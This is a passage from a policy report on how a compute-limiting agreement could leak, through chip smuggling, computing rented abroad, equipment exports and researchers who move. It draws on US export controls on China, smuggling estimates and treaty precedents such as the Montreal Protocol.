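A compute agreement binds only the states that join it. Chips, computing work, factory equipment and researchers can move to countries where its rules do not apply. The best evidence on this leakage comes from the export controls that the United States has used since October 2022 to try to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

| Route | Restriction behind it | Main countermeasure | What remains |
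|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Bans on sales to some countries; higher prices under a production cap | Sales records, location checks, visits after delivery | Small batches and chips sold before tracking began |
| Computing rented abroad | Limits on owning chips or training at home | Checks on customers and on the work itself | Data centres in non-members; rentals split among providers |
| Exported manufacturing equipment | A production cap or a ban on chip sales | Sales and servicing only for members | Machines already delivered; homemade machines |
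| Research and factories that move | Research bans and production caps | Duties that follow people and firms abroad; paid work at home | Published methods and non-members' own experts |

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from alleged diversions outside China and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each seems to handle, and gives about 700,000.

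The calculation from alleged diversions depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Before any discount for false allegations, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators and journalists had found 80% of all smuggling, but 2.8 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI considers detection rates across that range plausible and uses a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

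ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 452,000. Both estimates build on the model that CNAS (2025) used to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems. New information can also change the results a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after one indictment became public.

Courts had confirmed little of the alleged smuggling when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. One plea deal concerned 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. Two unproven cases accounted for almost 90% of the alleged volume.

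In the larger case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send Supermicro servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Converge Digest reports that the indictment describes $2.5 billion in purchases, and that prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged inspections and used thousands of dummy servers to fool officials and compliance staff. Supermicro, the American company that made the servers, is not a defendant.

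In the other case, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing processors, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Trade records provide indirect evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries classify goods. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only shipments whose documents named restricted chips. It found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, between 2023 and 2025.

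One owner with 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 44 days at 40% of full speed. Many known deals are far smaller, and one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At the same speed, 300 H100s would need about three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Ordinary black-market sales could therefore undermine a low training cap, but a high one is at risk mainly if a government gathers the chips in one place.

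Timing a chip's replies, as described earlier, would help even though it gives only a rough location. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, while a chip across the strait in Malaysia can reply in one or two. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A dummy server could not reply because it lacks the real chip's secret key.

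So far, location reporting has had only limited trials. In 2025 US officials hid tracking devices in some server shipments, and Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators report where their chips are. The software is optional, so a smuggler can leave it off. An agreement would have to make reporting a condition of sale and treat a chip that stops reporting as missing until someone finds it.

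### The autumn 2026 crackdown

Three times in 2026, President Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly held it up, according to unnamed officials cited by Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied part of this account. Trump later suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

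In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Export-control specialist Chris McGuire said the listing had no effect as written because it left out a key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

Members of a compute agreement could be reluctant to act on evidence of smuggling if they feared damaging trade or the agreement itself. The agreement could make delay harder by letting its inspectorate suspend chip deliveries to a company that cannot account for its stock, without waiting for a minister's approval.

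### Computing rented abroad

A company that cannot buy restricted chips can rent them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than they get from Chinese chipmakers (904,000), legal imports (460,000) or smuggling. The rental estimate is also the least certain of the four, because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers.

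The practice grew out of a gap in an October 2023 US rule, which barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not expressly cover renting out a chip's computing power, so data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries bought chips and served Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). US officials also worried that Chinese firms were buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026).

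Delays over long-distance connections may not prevent Chinese developers from using this computing for large training runs, because the chips have to communicate quickly with each other but not with the customer. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delays, but a commenter on the article disagreed, and a reported case supports the commenter. According to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to bring the finished models home.

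A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close the gap. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An H100 scores 15,840 on that measure, as it does in the earlier treaty draft, so the threshold comes to:

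12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% of full speed, those chips need 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold would catch a frontier developer, but it is too high to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule also covers chips already installed if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers models trained for Chinese companies, and that suppliers should be suspicious if a data centre cannot provide enough information about its customers. Licence requirements now also apply to most chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

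The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might stay below it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Nobody can yet judge how well the rule works, because data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Renting is a smaller problem for an agreement that limits how chips are used. Inspectors at a declared facility would check what the chips are being used for, so a foreign customer could train a prohibited model there no more easily than a domestic customer could. Inspectors would still need customers' names to spot someone who divides a training run among several facilities. They could not inspect data centres in non-member states, and only limits on chip supply can keep those centres small.

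### Equipment, factories and researchers

If members cap production or refuse to sell chips to outsiders, non-members have a reason to make their own chips. A chip factory needs machines from several countries, so every major supplier has to refuse to sell them to non-members. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, US rules from December 2024 on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory aimed to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. US restrictions are stricter than those of some allies, and Global News reports that US senators want to make the Netherlands and Japan match them.

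A lot of chipmaking equipment still reaches China, much of it legally, because the controls cover only certain tools and customers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, earned nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, according to *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*. That was well above what customs data implied. An analyst explained that the toolmakers have expanded their manufacturing in Southeast Asia, so rising Chinese imports from the region do not necessarily indicate evasion. Inspectors who relied on American export records would miss machines made there, so the agreement should require every machine to be registered, wherever it is built.

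Research is easier to move than a factory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that even a few leading researchers could greatly strengthen a non-member state's AI programme. The research ban in its draft agreement would therefore apply to member states' citizens and companies anywhere, and researchers could face arrest even if they had moved abroad. Paying former AI developers to do safer work would also make them more expensive for a non-member to hire.

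These measures would not stop a non-member from training its own experts. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's hardware advantage. That may be too optimistic. At the rates of progress used earlier, 1,000 H100s could do the work of 100,000 after roughly two to four years. A small country working alone would probably progress more slowly, but it could use anything members published before the ban.

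### Export controls and shared limits

The smuggling of US-restricted chips into China may exaggerate how much smuggling would occur between members. China does not forbid the resale of these chips, and in 2024 reporters found dozens of distributors advertising them openly. The Chinese government called the new rule on rented computing "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". If China had accepted the same limits as the United States, its customs officers and police would be expected to enforce them, and a Chinese company could not use smuggled chips in a declared data centre. Smuggling into China is a better guide to how much smuggling would occur into a non-member that rejects the limits.

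Shared limits may also last longer than one country's export controls, because a government can loosen its own controls whenever its priorities change but would need the other members' consent under a treaty. The United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 after three months, and a January 2026 rule opened the way for licensed sales of the much faster H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, more than the median estimate for the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

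However, a government that wants to hold back a rival has a strong reason to look for that rival's violations. Under shared limits, it must also police its own companies, and it might prefer not to examine them closely. A state that secretly diverted chips could also order its customs service to help, which private smugglers cannot do.

### How a cap rewards those outside it

With the production cap in the earlier example, the world would have 50 million H100-equivalents after a year instead of 100 million. If a 1% price increase reduces the number of chips buyers want by 1%, halving the supply doubles the price, from $30,000 to $60,000 per H100. If buyers are twice as sensitive to price, the price rises to about $42,000. A training cap would reduce demand and make the increase smaller.

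Smuggled chips in China have sometimes sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. That premium is enough to support a black market, and a cap could raise prices by as much, but different people would profit. Members would pay the higher price too, so a smuggler who bought chips legally would profit only if outsiders paid even more. A thief, a manufacturer with hidden output or a non-member with its own factory would gain the full increase. A factory whose costs are 50% above TSMC's would struggle to compete today but could do well if prices doubled.

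### China's drive for its own chips

This may already be happening in China, with export controls helping to fund its chip industry. After the United States restricted Nvidia's best chips, Chinese buyers had to turn to local suppliers, which have now provided about twice as much computing power as legal imports, based on ChinaTalk's figures. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that selling China less powerful chips discourages it from developing its own, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*.

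But China might have built that industry anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Those restrictions could show a long-standing wish for independence, although earlier American bans may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on foreign supplies.

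The controls on equipment and memory also seem to have slowed China down. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The export controls have probably both increased China's demand for domestic chips and reduced its ability to make them. A production cap without equipment controls would increase demand for non-members' chips but not restrict their supply. Members should therefore agree on equipment controls before adopting any cap.

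### Getting other states to join

Non-members could start with a lot of hardware even without new factories. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. If those shares applied to a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, other countries would have about 7 million. A country with a tenth of that could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about six weeks. Supply controls take several years to reduce such a stock, so countries that host many chips need to join at the start.

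MIRI proposes rewards and penalties. Members would share access to their computing for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Non-members would lose access to chips and manufacturing equipment, and members could ban imports of non-members' AI services.

Members could give countries that joined access to a large amount of computing power while keeping the chips in declared facilities, so that no country gained more chips to hide. Suppose they reserved 200,000 H100-equivalents for this, a tenth of one year's allowance for approved uses in the earlier example. Running the 100-billion-parameter model at 10% of full speed, those chips could produce about 8.6 billion answers of 1,000 tokens a day, roughly one for every person in the world. A country that wanted independence from foreign suppliers might still refuse the offer, because members could cut off its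 access.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with a similar incentive problem. A country outside it could have made and sold the chemicals that members gave up. Members therefore banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member that proved it was complying with the limits could be exempted. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and received money to convert their factories. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

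The different deadlines also created a black market. In the 1990s smugglers brought chemicals from countries that could still make them into the United States, where production was ending and a tax had raised prices. A compute agreement with a looser cap for some members would probably have the same problem. The agreement would also be harder to sustain, because AI developers have no substitute for fast chips, whereas manufacturers soon had affordable substitutes for most of the banned chemicals. Scientists can detect illegal ozone-destroying emissions by sampling the air, but illicit chips leave no comparable trace.

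The Nuclear Suppliers Group more closely resembles a plan to sell only to the agreement's members. Exporting countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Since 1992 the group's members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. The group includes the United States, Russia and China, so rivals can run a supplier group together.

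The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not legally binding, and its members have made exceptions for political reasons, as when they exempted India in 2008 at American urging. Private suppliers also got around the controls. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had some of the parts made in Malaysia. Chip suppliers would be easier to control because there are fewer of them, but a single exception for a favoured ally could make the others less willing to refuse sales.

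If a non-member still pursued superintelligence, MIRI would have members escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that withdrew would have to help neutralise its clusters over 12 months and could face the same measures afterwards. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how to treat a state that breaks the rules, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Sanctions made its programme costly but did not prevent it. Attacks on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could also start a war. Sanctions are most likely to work on countries that depend on members for trade and still have few chips.

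### The San Francisco Declaration

Some chip-supplying countries are already coordinating without China. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration as part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. In the text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they commit to protect sensitive AI technologies from theft, illicit transfer and "acquisition by hostile actors", and propose five working groups.

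The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. South Korea and Japan, which supply memory and chipmaking equipment, signed it, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, the home countries of the important suppliers TSMC and ASML, did not. The Netherlands might sign later, since TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için* lists it as a participant in Pax Silica.

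The signatories want to build more AI, and one of the working groups is to promote its adoption in key industries. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

The working groups could still help prepare for a compute agreement, for example by agreeing on which machines to track and how to share records of suspicious orders. The same coalition could deny equipment to non-members once China had joined the agreement. But the signatories would have to start selling chips to China that the United States now withholds, and China would have to help enforce supply controls much like those it now condemns.
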